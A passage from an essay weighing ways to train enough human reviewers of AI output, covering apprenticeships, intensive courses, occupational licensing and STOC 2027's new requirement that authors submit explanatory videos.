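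Paid apprenticeships could replace the income that junior work used to bring in. Kellogg Insight suggests government grants or loans, or contracts under which trainees work for lower pay for some time after they qualify. Either would directly address the problem in Garicano and Rayo's model, but somebody has to pay, and a firm can spend a subsidy on juniors it would have hired anyway.

Intensive courses are possible, but they train few people at a time. *AI Technicians* (2025) describes a full-time programme with 15 to 25 learners a year, whose results improved over four years. Its organisers tested learners before and after the course, which shows progress but not whether another kind of training would have worked as well. They acknowledge that many employers couldn't release staff full-time. At 25 graduates a year, the programme would need more than nine years to train the 230 reviewers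 that one company needed.

Licensing would set a minimum standard but reduce the number of reviewers. Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?*, estimated that licensing reduces the number of people in an American occupation by 17% to 27%. If a licence cut the number of AI reviewers by 20%, the rest would have to recognise 25% more errors per check to catch as many as before. That could happen if many unlicensed reviewers were very weak. A nuclear operator's licence is for a particular plant that changes slowly, but an AI reviewer's exam could be out of date within months. Licensing therefore makes more sense for knowledge of a field, such as medicine or electrical engineering, than for knowledge of a particular AI system.

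STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to test understanding more directly. For its 2027 edition, it requires a video of an author explaining each submitted paper. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but the rule gives them a reason to learn what their paper proves. An author could memorise a script written by AI, and it is too early to know how often the videos will expose this. By November 2026 the conference's public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as either of the previous two editions received, so the committee also needs more people who can tell whether an explanation makes sense.
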